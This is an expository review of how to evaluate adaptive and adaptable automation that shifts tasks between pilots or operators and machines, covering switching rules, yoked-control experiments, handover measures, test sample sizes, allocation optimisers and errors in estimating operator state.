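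Designers can reduce rapid switching by using two thresholds. For example, the computer might take over when the error reaches 200 feet and return the task only when the error falls below 100 feet. They can also set a minimum time between changes, or require the condition to persist before control changes. But an aircraft descending at 1,800 feet a minute loses 300 feet during a ten-second delay. An evaluator should therefore test the rule with conditions that hover near the threshold, to provoke rapid switching, and with conditions that deteriorate quickly, to check whether the computer takes over too late.

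### The decision, the handover and the way back

With adaptable automation, the operator has to notice that a change is needed and find time to make it. O'Hara and Higgins point out that this extra work may come just when the operator wants help because the workload is already high. Adaptive automation removes that work but can surprise people. O'Hara and Higgins cite Inagaki and Sheridan, who expect operators to accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, and to resist one that stops them from doing what they want.

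A driving experiment by Itoh and Inagaki (2014) illustrates the second reaction. When a driver began to steer towards a passing vehicle, the system gave an alert, stiffened the steering wheel or took over the steering. Taking over prevented collisions most effectively, but drivers found it less acceptable than the other two responses. An evaluator who measured only collisions would miss the risk that drivers switch the system off.

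The rule also has to specify how much of a task to transfer. Transferring a whole task gives the operator a clear role, while transferring part of it requires new teamwork between the operator and the automation. Lagu, in *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, compared heart-rate and performance triggers, each with complete and partial reallocation, and found that the effect of the trigger on errors depended on how much was reallocated. A designer who tests the triggers first and then chooses the amount could therefore pick the wrong combination.

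Miller and colleagues suggest looking for convenient places to hand over tasks. They draw the tasks as a network and use a version of Price's matrix to mark those that a person and a machine could do about equally well. If two clusters of tasks have only one link between them, the operator and the machine need to exchange little information when one cluster is handed over.

Operators need to know that a change of control has happened. Research on automation modes has shown that operators often don't notice changes. An announcement can solve this, but it can also interrupt an urgent task.

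Finally, the rule needs a condition for reducing automation, or automation would increase during each busy period and stay high. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* argues that automation should scale itself down when things become quiet, because too little work can be as harmful as too much.

Some systems return work to operators for reasons other than workload. In General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, operators can choose manual, semi-automated or automatic control of normal operations, but the system reverts to manual after an abnormal condition such as an emergency shutdown. This prevents the automation from acting outside its boundary conditions. It also gives operators extra work at the start of an emergency, when a workload trigger would take work away from them. A test of such a system has to include an emergency, because that is when the automatic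 change occurs.

### Choosing the comparisons

Many experiments compare a switching rule only with manual control. In a study by Shaw and colleagues (2010), students controlling three drones performed better when they could choose among more levels of automation. O’Hara and Higgins object that any automation might have helped, whether or not it could change. To justify switching, a designer needs to compare it with the best static allocation.

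An experiment Parasuraman published with other colleagues in 2009 did include a static allocation. Students supervising simulated drones and ground vehicles had to notice when targets moved on a map. In the static condition, they always had automated target recognition. In the adaptive condition, they received it only if their detection of changes fell below a set standard. They detected more changes and reported lower workload in the adaptive condition, but their situation awareness was about the same. More automation can't explain the advantage, because the adaptive condition provided help only to those who needed it.

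Evaluators should also compare an adaptive rule with one that lets operators choose when to switch. If the operators' choices work as well as the adaptive rule, designers can avoid the sensors it needs and the unexpected changes of control it causes. If operators choose badly or find the extra decision burdensome, the adaptive rule has an advantage.

A yoked control tests whether the timing of the changes matters. The researcher pairs each participant in the adaptive group with someone who gets the same sequence of changes. If the first person's brain activity triggers automation from 2 minutes 10 seconds to 2 minutes 25 seconds, the partner gets automation for the same 15 seconds, whatever the partner is doing or feeling. Both get the same amount of automation and number of changes, so any consistent advantage for the adaptive group should come from the timing.

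However, a yoked control does not show whether switching is worthwhile, so an evaluation also needs to compare the adaptive rule with a static allocation. Suppose people make 10 errors with the adaptive rule, 20 with the yoked sequence and 10 with a static allocation. The rule beats the yoked control only because badly timed changes do harm, and the static allocation does just as well without any switching.

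### Experiments with yoked controls

In *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001) ran one of the clearest tests of the timing of control changes. They assigned 36 students to three groups of 12. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target while counting high tones among low ones. The computer sometimes took over the joystick task.

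For the adaptive group, the changes depended on the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. The software used three EEG frequency bands to calculate an engagement index, 20 times beta divided by the sum of alpha and theta. It updated the index every two seconds from the previous 20 seconds of data and compared it with the person's resting level. In one 16-minute trial, the person got the task when engagement was low and the computer took it when engagement was high. In the other, the researchers reversed the rule so that it pushed people further from their resting level. The second group was yoked to the first, and the third received the same number of changes in a random order.

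Averaged over both trials, the tracking error was 8.55 in the adaptive group, 11.06 in the yoked group and 10.45 in the random group. The adaptive group also gave much lower workload ratings. The comparison with the reversed rule strengthens the evidence that timing mattered, because the adaptive group had less tracking error with the sensible rule than any group had in any other condition. People spent about the same time in manual and automatic control under both rules, so the total amount of automation does not explain the difference.

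With the sensible rule, the software changed who had control an average of 69 times in 16 minutes, or about once every 14 seconds. People could tolerate this because taking over meant only moving a joystick. A pilot has much more to find out before taking over the vertical path, and could hardly do so every 14 seconds. The experiment shows that brain signals can be used to time a simple handover well, but a rule for a cockpit would have to act far less often.

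Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, used the same index with more demanding tasks. Students tracked a target, managed fuel tanks and watched for failures in an automated system while trying to remember the readings on other gauges. For half of the students, the EEG index timed changes of control in the tracking task. Each of the others was yoked to one of these students and received the same sequence of changes. In a second experiment with different students, half could press a key to automate tracking for ten seconds at will, and the others received their partners' sequences. Each experiment began with 40 people and excluded four who could not perform the tasks adequately, leaving 36.

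The table compares the results. Workload is scored from 0 to 100, and lower values are better throughout. The tracking scores of Prinzel and colleagues cannot be compared with those of Bailey and colleagues.

| Experiment | Measure | Own timing | Yoked | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prinzel and colleagues, EEG | Tracking error | 8.55 | 11.06 | Yes |
| | Workload | 63.7 | 88.0 | Yes |
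| Bailey and colleagues, EEG | Tracking error | 29.8 | 28.1 | No |
| | Fuel management error | 159.8 | 146.3 | No |
| | Workload | 58.6 | 63.3 | No |
| Bailey and colleagues, key press | Tracking error | 33.6 | 27.2 | No |
| | Fuel management error | 182.8 | 127.7 | Yes |
| | Workload | 73.5 | 60.5 | Yes |

EEG timing did not significantly improve performance in the harder job, but it did help some people's situation awareness. Yoked participants whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to over-trusting automation remembered fewer gauge readings than other yoked participants, but this tendency made little difference among participants with EEG timing.

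The advantage may have disappeared because Bailey and colleagues took each person's baseline during practice on the tasks instead of at rest, so the rule switched at a different point. People also had more tasks to do, and could have spent the time they gained on any of them. Researchers from the same university, using the same index, found a large benefit in one job and none in another, so a designer can't assume that a successful trigger will work in a new job.

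Wilson and Russell (2007) obtained a larger improvement with a combination of signals from the brain, heart and eyes. Their participants controlled four simulated drones and picked out targets to bomb. When the signals indicated high workload, the system slowed the task down and made messages about the drones' condition easier to reach. Performance improved by 50%. Wilson and Russell also gave help at random times, and people did significantly better when its timing followed their own signals. O'Hara and Higgins wrongly criticise the study for comparing the help only with no help.

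A more serious difficulty is that slowing the task gives people more time but doesn't transfer any of their work. Feigh and colleagues distinguish changes in who performs a function from changes in when tasks occur, how the system interacts with people and what information it presents. Wilson and Russell tested changes in timing and presentation, so their 50% figure is evidence that physiological signals can detect when people need help, but it provides little evidence about handovers.

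### Giving work back to the person

Other experiments have tested whether a period of manual work keeps people alert. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had people without professional training track a target and manage fuel during three 30-minute sessions while automation watched the engine instruments. Two groups temporarily took over the engine task. One group did so on a schedule, and in the other the change also depended on how well the person was doing. A third group never took it over.

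When the automation later failed, people who had spent time doing the engine task by hand were about 66% better at detecting the failures. Of the studies that O'Hara and Higgins found, this was the only one that specifically tested whether adaptive automation helps people deal with automation failures.

The result is good evidence that occasional manual work improves monitoring. It is weaker evidence for using a sophisticated trigger, since monitoring also improved when the task returned to the operator on a schedule. A designer might get much of the benefit by returning the task at a quiet, predictable time, which would also be easier to test.

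Earlier experiments with fixed schedules looked at how long each spell should last. In 1995 Scallen, Hancock and Duley had six pilots perform three flight tasks, with control of tracking alternating every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Tracking was best with 15-second cycles, and workload did not differ significantly. Hadley and colleagues repeated the comparison with nine people in 1998. Tracking was again best at 15 seconds, but participants reported more workload. Their brain responses to tones in the five seconds after each change were also slower and weaker, a sign that they had less attention to spare. They seem to have tracked better by working harder, which people might not be able to keep up through a long flight.

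Scallen and Hancock (2001), in *Implementing Adaptive Function Allocation*, replaced the fixed schedule with a rule based on both pilots' performance and mission events. In a simulation, pilots tracked a target, monitored systems and identified surface targets. Their tracking normally got worse when a surface target first appeared, but adaptive allocation prevented this. They also monitored systems better, although that task was never automated. But tracking became more variable when the rule transferred only part of the tracking task. This is a reason to test partial handovers separately, even if they seem less disruptive than complete ones.

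*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human machine system performance* (2013) argues that performance losses at handover make regular cycling between manual and automatic control a problematic long-term strategy. Di Nocera, Camilli and Terenzi (2007) found that even a small change can be disruptive. Students played Tetris with or without a projection of where the falling block would land, and adding or removing this aid disrupted the mental rotation that the game requires. The changes followed a schedule, so better timing might have reduced the disruption.

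Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, varied the level of automation independently of how long it was used. People performed a control task and a secondary monitoring task. The researchers automated the control task at a low, intermediate or high level for 20, 40 or 60% of the time, and compared these combinations with fully manual and fully automated control.

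The level of automation mainly determined situation awareness and performance on the control task. Performance was best at a low level, while situation awareness was better at intermediate levels. The share of time under automation mainly affected workload and the monitoring task, which improved as that share increased. But combining the best level with the best share of time did not produce the best allocation. A designer who chose them in separate experiments could miss this, so the final test has to use the combination that operators will have.

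### Adaptive or adaptable

Bailey and colleagues found that people who could choose when to automate the tracking task managed fuel worse than their yoked partners and reported about 21% more workload, even though both had the same automation at the same times. Deciding when to use the automation had become an additional task. People who used it more often also tracked worse, but this does not show that switching harmed their tracking, because people who were already tracking badly had more reason to use it.

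The design of the key probably increased the burden, because each press turned on the automation for only ten seconds and anyone who wanted a longer rest had to keep pressing. By contrast, a pilot who hands the altitude targets to the computer can leave them there until something changes.

In an experiment by Kidwell and colleagues (2012), students supervised several simulated vehicles, and the level of automation changed either at their command or when their performance changed. They performed better and felt more confident when they gave the commands, though their workload was higher. The National Academies quote a 2021 review by Calhoun, who found that adaptable automation had generally produced better results than adaptive automation on performance, workload and people's preferences. Calhoun also cautioned that few studies had compared the two. Kidwell's and Bailey's teams, however, found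 that workload was higher when people controlled the changes themselves.

The case for adaptable automation is therefore stronger on performance than on workload. According to the National Academies, people who choose a change can anticipate and prepare for it, but they may become too busy to make one. This suggests leaving ordinary changes to the operator and letting the machine act when the operator can't respond in time, as the ground-collision avoidance system in fighter aircraft does.

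In *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* (2013), Li, Sarter and colleagues tested a different combination, a hybrid scheme in which the system chose the level of automation but the operator could override it. They compared it with a fixed allocation, a purely adaptive scheme and a purely adaptable one. Students moved a simulated robotic arm by planning its path, adjusting cameras and operating hand controls. Automation could help them avoid collisions and follow the path, either by giving guidance or by taking control.

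The hybrid scheme improved performance and reduced workload in routine scenarios, and people preferred it to the fixed and adaptive schemes. O'Hara and Higgins count this as support for combining triggers, but Li and colleagues attribute the benefits mainly to "excessive use of high levels of automation" under the hybrid scheme. If so, a fixed allocation at a high level of automation might have worked as well.

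The experiment needed two further comparisons. A group with a static allocation, fixed at the level of automation people used most, would show whether they gained anything from being able to change it. A yoked group, given the same sequence of levels without choosing it, would show whether the operators' choices were well timed. An evaluator should also make the automation fail, in case the lumberjack effect applies and operators cope worse with failures at higher levels of automation.

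Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2011) found that more automation helped people in simulated reconnaissance missions whether or not they were busy, but the switching itself harmed performance when they were busy. Adaptive systems usually intervene when workload is high, so they may have to act before the operator becomes overloaded.

### Measuring a handover

Averages over a whole trial can hide a bad handover. If a pilot flies well for 27 minutes but loses track of the altitude for 20 seconds after taking over, the average altitude error may still be small. Evaluators should measure the period just after each change separately, as Hadley and colleagues did with brain responses. For the descent, they could record how long the pilot takes to make the first correct input, how far the aircraft strays before then, and whether anyone finishes the task that was under way.

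*Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making* (Roth, Klein and colleagues, 2022) recommends using several complementary measures: the outcome, how people reached it, their own assessments and physiological signals. It also recommends testing with realistic scenarios that include mentally demanding situations and edge cases, which lie near the limits of what the technology or the person can handle. A single measure can mislead. In the 15-second cycles, for example, frequent switching would have seemed harmless if judged by tracking alone.

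To measure situation awareness, Bailey and colleagues blanked the screen after each trial and asked for the current values on five displays. This is an objective test of memory, but a person could remember the oil pressure without knowing whether the pilot or the automation is controlling the aircraft. After a handover, an evaluator should ask which functions the pilot now has, which mode is active and which restriction comes next. Asking only at the end of a trial would miss any confusion the pilot had already resolved. Stopping the simulation just after a change would catch it, but evaluators should do this at unpredictable times so that pilots don't prepare for the questions.

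The signal that triggers changes of control should not be the main measure of success. A rule that shifts control based on heart rate may keep heart rate within the desired range without making the flight safer. Prinzel and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring tracking, tone counting and workload ratings as well as the EEG index.

### How many handovers to test

There are 12 ways to change from one of the four cockpit allocations to another. Testing each change once in each of Johnson's 90 simulated conditions would take 12 × 90 = 1,080 runs. Testing each change at ten different points in the descent would raise the total to 10,800. At 28 minutes a run, that is 5,040 hours in a simulator, or almost two and a half years of 40-hour weeks.

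An evaluator could not reproduce all 90 conditions with real pilots, because they have their own habits and limits. Keeping only Johnson's ten scenarios reduces the total to 1,200 flights, but one pilot per combination is weak evidence about pilots in general. Using nine pilots per combination brings the total back to 10,800 flights.

Showing that handovers rarely fail is a separate problem. Suppose each handover fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that *n* in a row succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the probability of 3,000 successes in a row would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. An evaluator who sees no failures in about 3,000 handovers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. With one handover per flight, that many handovers take 1,400 hours. If one fails, the evaluator needs about 4,700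 handovers in total to support the same claim.

The figure of 3,000 also applies only to the mix of changes and conditions in the test. If most of the handovers took place in calm weather, the result is weak evidence of reliability in a strong tailwind. Showing the same reliability separately for each of the 12 changes would take about 36,000 handovers. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is also not especially low, since an airline with 1,000 flights a day and one handover per flight could average one failure a day.

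Ordinary experiments fall far short of these numbers. If 36 people each make one handover and none fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 8%, at the same level of confidence. Having each person make more handovers does not fully solve the problem, because someone who misunderstands the display may fail repeatedly, and someone who has just practised a handover 20 times will be better prepared than a pilot who faces one unexpectedly after months without any. In the experiment by Prinzel and colleagues, for example, the adaptive group went through about 827 changes under the sensible rule, but only 12 people made them.

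Designers can reduce the amount of testing by restricting the rule for changing allocations. If the four allocations run from most to least automated and the crew can move only one step at a time, the number of possible changes falls from 12 to six. If the rule also forbids optional changes shortly before an altitude restriction, evaluators can drop those cases, provided they test that the software enforces the ban. They still have to test changes that the automation forces on the pilot when it reaches its limits, because no rule can postpone those. Simulation can help identify the worst moments for these forced changes, and evaluators can then test those moments with many pilots instead of testing every combination with only a few flights.

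## Software that reallocates work during operation

The switching rules in those experiments mostly relied on one signal and moved one task. Software can also compare whole allocations while the work is under way. It estimates the state of the person, the machine and the job, such as how busy the pilot is and how far the aircraft has strayed from its path. It then gives each possible allocation a score that is higher for worse predicted results, adds a penalty for every task that would move between the person and the machine, and picks the allocation with the lowest total. It repeats this every few seconds, or whenever something important changes.

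### The objective function

The formula that the software tries to minimise is its objective function. A general version is:

*J* = Σ (*aT* + *bW* − *cQ*) + *λN*

The sum runs over all the tasks. For each task, *T* is the time the assigned party is expected to need, *W* is the workload the task is expected to add, and *Q* is the expected quality of the result. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* set how much each of these matters. *N* is the number of tasks that would move to a different party, and *λ* is the penalty for each move.

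Suppose the computer is setting both the altitude and speed targets when a late clearance arrives. For the altitude task, the software predicts a penalty over the next minute of 6 if the computer keeps it and 4 if the pilot takes over. For the speed task, it predicts 3 with the computer and 5 with the pilot. Each reassignment adds a penalty of 3. All these numbers are invented.

| Altitude targets | Speed targets | Cost of the tasks | Changes | Total with penalty |
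|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | Computer | 6 + 3 = 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Pilot | Computer | 4 + 3 = 7 | 1 | 10 |
| Computer | Pilot | 6 + 5 = 11 | 1 | 14 |
| Pilot | Pilot | 4 + 5 = 9 | 2 | 15 |

The penalty makes the software leave both tasks with the computer instead of giving the altitude targets to the pilot. But the penalty applies once, while the reduction of 2 from switching recurs every minute. If the software plans five minutes ahead, the total is 45 for keeping the present allocation and 35 + 3 = 38 for changing it, so it should switch. Switching gives a lower total whenever the new allocation will last more than a minute and a half. An evaluator therefore needs to know both how far ahead the software plans and how large the penalty is.

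Designers add the penalty to limit the rapid switching that the simpler rules caused. *SAHRTA* (2020), which describes a system for adapting robots to a person's workload, warns of a "yo-yo effect" in which frequent changes raise workload. It also says that switching too rarely may bring no benefit, and leaves the right frequency as an open question.

Published systems penalise different things. In *A Task Allocation Framework for Human Multi-Robot Collaborative Settings*, Lippi, Di Lillo and Marino (2022) minimise time plus workload minus quality, and measure switching as the time an agent needs to get from one task to the next, for example to change tools or walk across the room. This measure suits their test job, in which one person and two robot arms fill a box, but it would miss most of the burden in a cockpit, where the pilot stays in place and has to work out what the computer was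 doing.

Their formula handles supervision well. If the robot's expected quality on a task is 0.6, the required minimum is 0.8 and a supervisor would add 0.3, the software can assign the person to supervise, and it counts the extra workload. The plan then includes the monitoring that Johnson found missing from many allocations. But time, workload and quality all have equal weight after scaling, so the software will lower average quality by 0.1 to reduce average workload by slightly more than 0.1. With the eight paper measures, designers judged such trade-offs themselves, but an optimiser needs them settled before it can run.

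### Rules, optimisation and learning

*Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues, 2025) reviews the methods robots use to share work with people and sorts them into three groups.

Rule-based systems reallocate work when a measurement crosses a limit. One gives the robot priority for a task if a score for the worker's posture exceeds a safe value. Another estimates fatigue from the worker's movements, hands tasks to the robot when fatigue gets too high, and returns them once the worker has recovered. Such fixed rules are easy to understand but may not cover everything that happens in a complicated job.

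Optimising systems minimise an objective function like the one above. In one such system, a person and a robot collect parts for assembly, and the software recalculates the plan each time the person picks a part. These methods are more flexible, but one objective may not suit every user, and the calculation can be too slow for live use. Some designers shorten it by considering only the tasks that are currently possible. An evaluator should time the calculation, because a plan that takes 20 seconds to compute is based on information that is 20 seconds old when the plan is ready.

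Learning systems adjust to the people they work with. One estimates a person's capabilities from the results of earlier tasks and assigns each new task to whichever party it predicts will do it best. Another uses heart signals to estimate stress and learns when the robot should lead or follow. Learning systems are less common than the other two kinds, but their number is growing.

Rules, optimisers and learning systems need different tests. An evaluator can check a rule with inputs just above and just below its limit. In an optimiser, a small change in one input can reassign several tasks at once, so the evaluator has to vary the inputs together. A learning system may also respond differently to the same inputs next month, which would make earlier test results out of date. Many systems combine these methods. One in the review optimises the plan beforehand, then reallocates tasks if the person's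 trust in the robot, or the robot's in the person, falls below a threshold, so it needs the tests for both optimisers and rules.

Lagomarsino and colleagues conclude that validation in real-world settings is still at an early stage.

### Whether the software works and whether the team does

An optimiser can minimise its objective every time and still make the team perform worse if the objective omits something important or the predictions are wrong. Schurr, Good and colleagues (2010) provide evidence of both problems in *A Testbed for Investigating Task Allocation Strategies*. Their software divided the work of directing aircraft on the ground at Dallas/Fort Worth airport between a controller and automation. It planned 15 minutes ahead in steps of 15 seconds, balancing the cost and quality of each assignment, lateness, and changes of assignment.

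In a worked example with four agents, no task changed hands once someone had started it, so the penalty worked as intended in the software. To find out whether controllers benefited, Schurr and colleagues ran eight trials with two experienced controllers, using a scenario of about 30 minutes with about two dozen aircraft. The static condition was a good baseline because automation helped there too, with a simple rota deciding which tasks it took, so the amount of help was not the main difference between the conditions.

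Both controllers said they preferred the dynamic version. Their ratings fell on five of the six workload scales, including effort and frustration, but the composite workload score rose from 49 to 55. None of the differences was statistically significant. The published p-values are all "greater than 1.0", which is impossible and presumably a misprint for 0.1. Schurr and colleagues call the results encouraging, but two people's comments are weak evidence, and the results do not include how well the traffic moved.

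*Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) offers stronger evidence about a team because it reports outcomes that matter to the team regardless of what the objective function contains. When a robot failed at something, software chose which operator should help it. Compared with choosing at random, this raised the team's success rate from 69% to 85% and cut the average time for the whole job from 633 to 572 seconds.

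Random choice is an easy baseline to beat, though. Local operators fixed almost every failure under both methods, while remote operators succeeded 40.5% of the time with random allocation and 55% with the software. If the team's rate is a simple average over all failures, local operators must have received about half of the failures under random allocation and about two-thirds with the software. A fixed rule that sends each failure to a local operator whenever one is free might achieve much of the same gain without estimating anyone's state.

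### Optimising for a simulated person

*A Computational Framework for Optimal Adaptive Function Allocation*, by Byeon, Choi and Hwang, describes software that simulates every possible allocation and picks the best for the current conditions. They developed it partly to reduce the need for "intensive human-subject studies".

They demonstrated it on a simulated disaster in which a person and a fleet of drones deliver relief supplies. A model of human work replaced the person, so there were no human participants. The published abstract presents the scenario as an illustration and gives no baseline, numerical outcome or running time. The website of Cognitive Autonomy for Human CPS, the research project behind the framework, lists several user studies of software that adjusts how much it helps a novice fly a drone, but none of function allocation.

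The demonstration can show that the optimiser finds good allocations for the simulated person, but not that they are good for a real one, because the optimiser and the evaluation use the same model of the person. If, for example, the model assumes that watching three drones takes up 20% of a person's attention when it really takes 60%, the optimiser will assign too much monitoring and the simulation won't reveal the problem. Running the chosen allocations with a different model of the person would be an easy first check before a trial with operators.

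Simulating every allocation also limits how large a job the software can handle. Two parties can divide 20 functions in more than a million ways, not counting the choice of when to switch.

### Trust scores in a maze

In *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function*, Baber, Waterson and colleagues propose using trust to allocate functions in teams of people and autonomous agents. They divide trust into three parts. Capability is whether a teammate can do the function now, which includes being in the right place and not already busy. Predictability is how likely the teammate is to succeed. Integrity is whether it keeps to the team's goals and to legal and ethical limits. Each member adjusts its trust in the others during the mission. If the most capable teammate has a low trust score, the team may do better choosing the next most capable.

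They explored the idea with four simulated agents in a maze: a leader, a collector of tokens, an agent that uses gates, and a neutral agent that helps the others. A red square is a token for the collector but a trap for the leader. They scored capability by converting the colours of interdependence analysis into numbers, from 3 for an agent that can do a function alone to 0 for one that can't do it at all, and adding them up.

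| Function | Leader | Collector | Gate-user | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move through the maze | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Help teammates | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Gather tokens | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Communicate | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 9 | 5 | 9 |

Baber and colleagues treat a low total as a sign that an agent is less flexible. An allocator would need the separate rows, because the total doesn't show which tasks an agent can do. The collector and the neutral agent both total 9, but the neutral agent can't gather tokens.

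The simulation involved no people and no baseline, and the paper gives neither a duration nor a numerical result. Its main finding is that the combined trust score rises and falls during the mission, as the idea of a ladder assumes. This shows that the score responds to events, but not whether allocating by trust gets a team out of the maze faster. That could be tested by running the same mazes with allocation by capability alone.

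### A robot that fits in around the person

The third system, described by Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2026) in *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning*, has been tested with real people. The software allocates tasks only to the robot, while the person can do whatever they like.

A camera follows the person's hand and the objects on the table. The software calculates the mutual information, a measure of how much one signal reveals about another, between the hand's movements and each object's. If the hand is close to an object and their movements are related, the software infers that the person is handling that object. When the entropy, or unpredictability, of the distance between the object and its destination falls, the object is settling into place. The software then compares the final position with a stored example to check whether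 the person put the object down correctly.

The software multiplies several factors for each task and gives the robot the task with the lowest result above zero. A factor of zero rules a task out, for instance when someone has finished it or the person is handling the object. A large language model, GPT-5.1, turns spoken requests into another factor: 0.01 if the person wants the robot to do the task, 100 if the person wants to do it, and 1 if they expressed no preference. The last factor is higher for objects nearer the person's hand.

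If one piece is 20 cm from the hand and another is 50 cm away, their distance factors are 1 and 0.4, so the robot takes the farther piece. If the person asks it to take the nearer one, that piece's cost drops to 0.01 and the robot takes it instead. The formula has no switching penalty, but the robot finishes its current task before considering a new request. This limits how often it can switch but also delays its response.

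Merlo and colleagues chose multiplication because it avoids tuning weights and makes each factor's effect easy to see. It also allows a single error to override the other factors. If the camera wrongly registers a piece as correctly placed, the piece's cost becomes zero and the robot will never place it. If the software mistakes a correct placement for a wrong one, it applies a factor of 0.001, and the robot will probably try to correct the placement immediately.

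In the first test of the complete system, one expert user assembled a seven-piece puzzle with a robot arm. The software recognised her moves, followed two spoken requests and had the robot move a piece she had put in the wrong place. Then 14 students and staff each assembled a 14-piece version twice. In one condition, they chose their own pieces and could tell the robot what to do. In the other, the software assigned pieces to both the person and the robot.

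People finished sooner and spent less time idle when they could choose. They also reported less frustration, but the other workload ratings did not differ significantly. Twelve of the 14 participants preferred choosing, one preferred the assigned version, and one had no preference. The language model interpreted every request correctly, though the pieces were easy to describe by colour, shape or position.

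The experiment provides evidence about a team, but it hardly tests the entropy-based monitoring. The tracking software was too slow to track 14 pieces, so the experimenter identified people's actions manually and the positions of the pieces were set in advance. Only the expert's session tested the monitoring.

The baseline also explains some of the gain in speed. With assigned pieces, the person and the robot always moved seven each, and the robot's speed determined how long the task took. When people could choose, they moved an average of 8.7 pieces and left the robot 5.3. If the robot needs the same time for every piece, that alone cuts its working time by about a quarter. A fixed plan that gave the person nine pieces and the robot five might have been just as fast. The trial also gave people the freedom to choose and the ability to instruct the robot at the same time. A third condition,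 with free choice but no spoken requests, would separate the two effects.

### Errors in estimating the operator's state

All these systems act on estimates, and a wrong estimate can produce a wrong allocation even if the optimiser works correctly. In the cockpit example, the software that planned five minutes ahead gave the altitude targets to the pilot because it predicted a cost of 4 a minute. If the pilot was tired and the true cost was more than 5.4, the computer should have kept the task.

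Software that detects operator overload can raise more false alarms than correct ones, even if it is fairly accurate. Suppose an operator is overloaded 10% of the time, and the software classifies both overload and normal workload correctly 80% of the time. In 100 checks, it will correctly detect 8 overloads and wrongly report 18. If it reallocates a task after each report, more than two-thirds of the reallocations will be unnecessary.

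Real estimates are often worse than that, especially for someone whose data the model wasn't trained on. *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking* (2026) reports a test with 72 people in which a model trained on all but one of them classified the workload of the person left out. Its balanced accuracy, which gives each workload level equal weight, was 43% using facial movements, 51% using task performance, and 53% using the best combination.

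*Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System* (2025) lists how a classifier rated the workload of 13 people as a flying task went through five levels of difficulty. The rating stayed low for four people and high for two. For three more, it went from high to low as the task got harder. It changed just once, from low to high, for only one person. Some of these ratings may be right, since people improve with practice and a skilled flyer may find the hardest level easy. But a rule that provided help whenever the rating was high would have given four people no help at any level and two people help at every level.

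Trust estimates can also mislead when people trust an unreliable robot. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), the scenario with an unreliable robot had the lowest task success, 33%, but the highest average trust. An allocator that gave more work to trusted robots would have favoured the worst one. The people were simulated, so the result depends on how the modellers assumed trust develops, but it is a good reason to test for this failure. Lagomarsino and colleagues describe one allocation method that assumes the software can observe trust perfectly. Another treats the person's state as uncertain and lets the robot ask a question before it decides.

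Software can estimate people's skill from their performance. Ali, Tilbury and Robert (2022), in *Considerations for Task Allocation in Human-Robot Teams*, describe a method that starts with a wide range of estimates of what an agent can do and narrows it after each success or failure. But if a few early failures lead the software to stop giving someone a task, it also stops collecting the evidence that could correct the estimate. Ali and colleagues suggest occasionally giving an agent a task that seems too hard, at the risk of failure. Because of that risk, trials of cockpit tasks should take place in a simulator.

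| Error | Effect on the allocation | Test that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Software rates a tired operator as fresh | Operator gets or keeps too much work | Test the same people rested and tired, and compare the estimates with their reaction times |
| Software rates a coping operator as overloaded | Needless handovers | Count handovers during easy periods |
| Trust stays high after a machine gets worse | Failing machine keeps its tasks | Make the machine less reliable without warning, and time how long the software takes to move its tasks |
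| Software underrates a person's skill after an unlucky start | Person never gets the task back | Stage early failures, then see whether good performance on related tasks restores it |

Evaluators should run these tests with people whose data was not used to train the estimator. *REVELIO* (2025), which covers 83 people and four applications, recommends validating workload models on the system's intended users and recording equipment. In that study, reaction time had a correlation of 0.48 with the real task load but only 0.23 with the load the model predicted.

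A simulation can also show how accurately the allocator needs to know the operator's state. The evaluator runs the same scenarios with the allocator receiving the simulated operator's true state, that state with realistic errors added, or one average value for all operators. If the true state gives much better results than the average, knowing the operator's state is useful. If the state with errors gives no better results than the average, the sensors are not yet accurate enough to help, and a simpler rule would work as well. A real operator's true state is unknown, but a yoked control can show whether responding to each person's own signals makes a difference.

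Ali and colleagues add that people may come to rely on the software that allocates the work, and be poorly prepared to allocate it themselves if the software stops. An evaluator can turn the software off partway through a run, without warning, and record how long the operators take to notice and which tasks nobody takes on.

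## Retesting when the system or its users learn

Price's matrix, interdependence tables and simulations all treat the abilities of the person and the machine as fixed. Even 3,000 successful handovers in a simulator are evidence only about the software version and pilots tested. Designers who divide the work in advance assume that the same machine and equally skilled people will do it later.

This assumption is reasonable for a conventional autopilot, which behaves much the same in its tenth year as in its first. Four kinds of change can make it false.

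| Change | Test results that may no longer hold | When to retest |
|---|---|---|
| A developer releases an updated model | The machine's boundary conditions, its entries in the interdependence table, and how many of its errors operators catch | Before each release |
| The model learns during use | The same results, plus any result carried over from one site to another | At set intervals, and whenever its answers to a fixed set of cases change by more than an agreed amount |
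| A person learns when to rely on the machine | How much people monitor, when they choose to switch, and anything measured with first-time users | After weeks or months of use, and whenever operators start checking noticeably more or less |
| A person loses skill through disuse | Performance after a takeover, and every rating of how well the person does the function by hand | When someone has gone longer than a set time without doing the function by hand |

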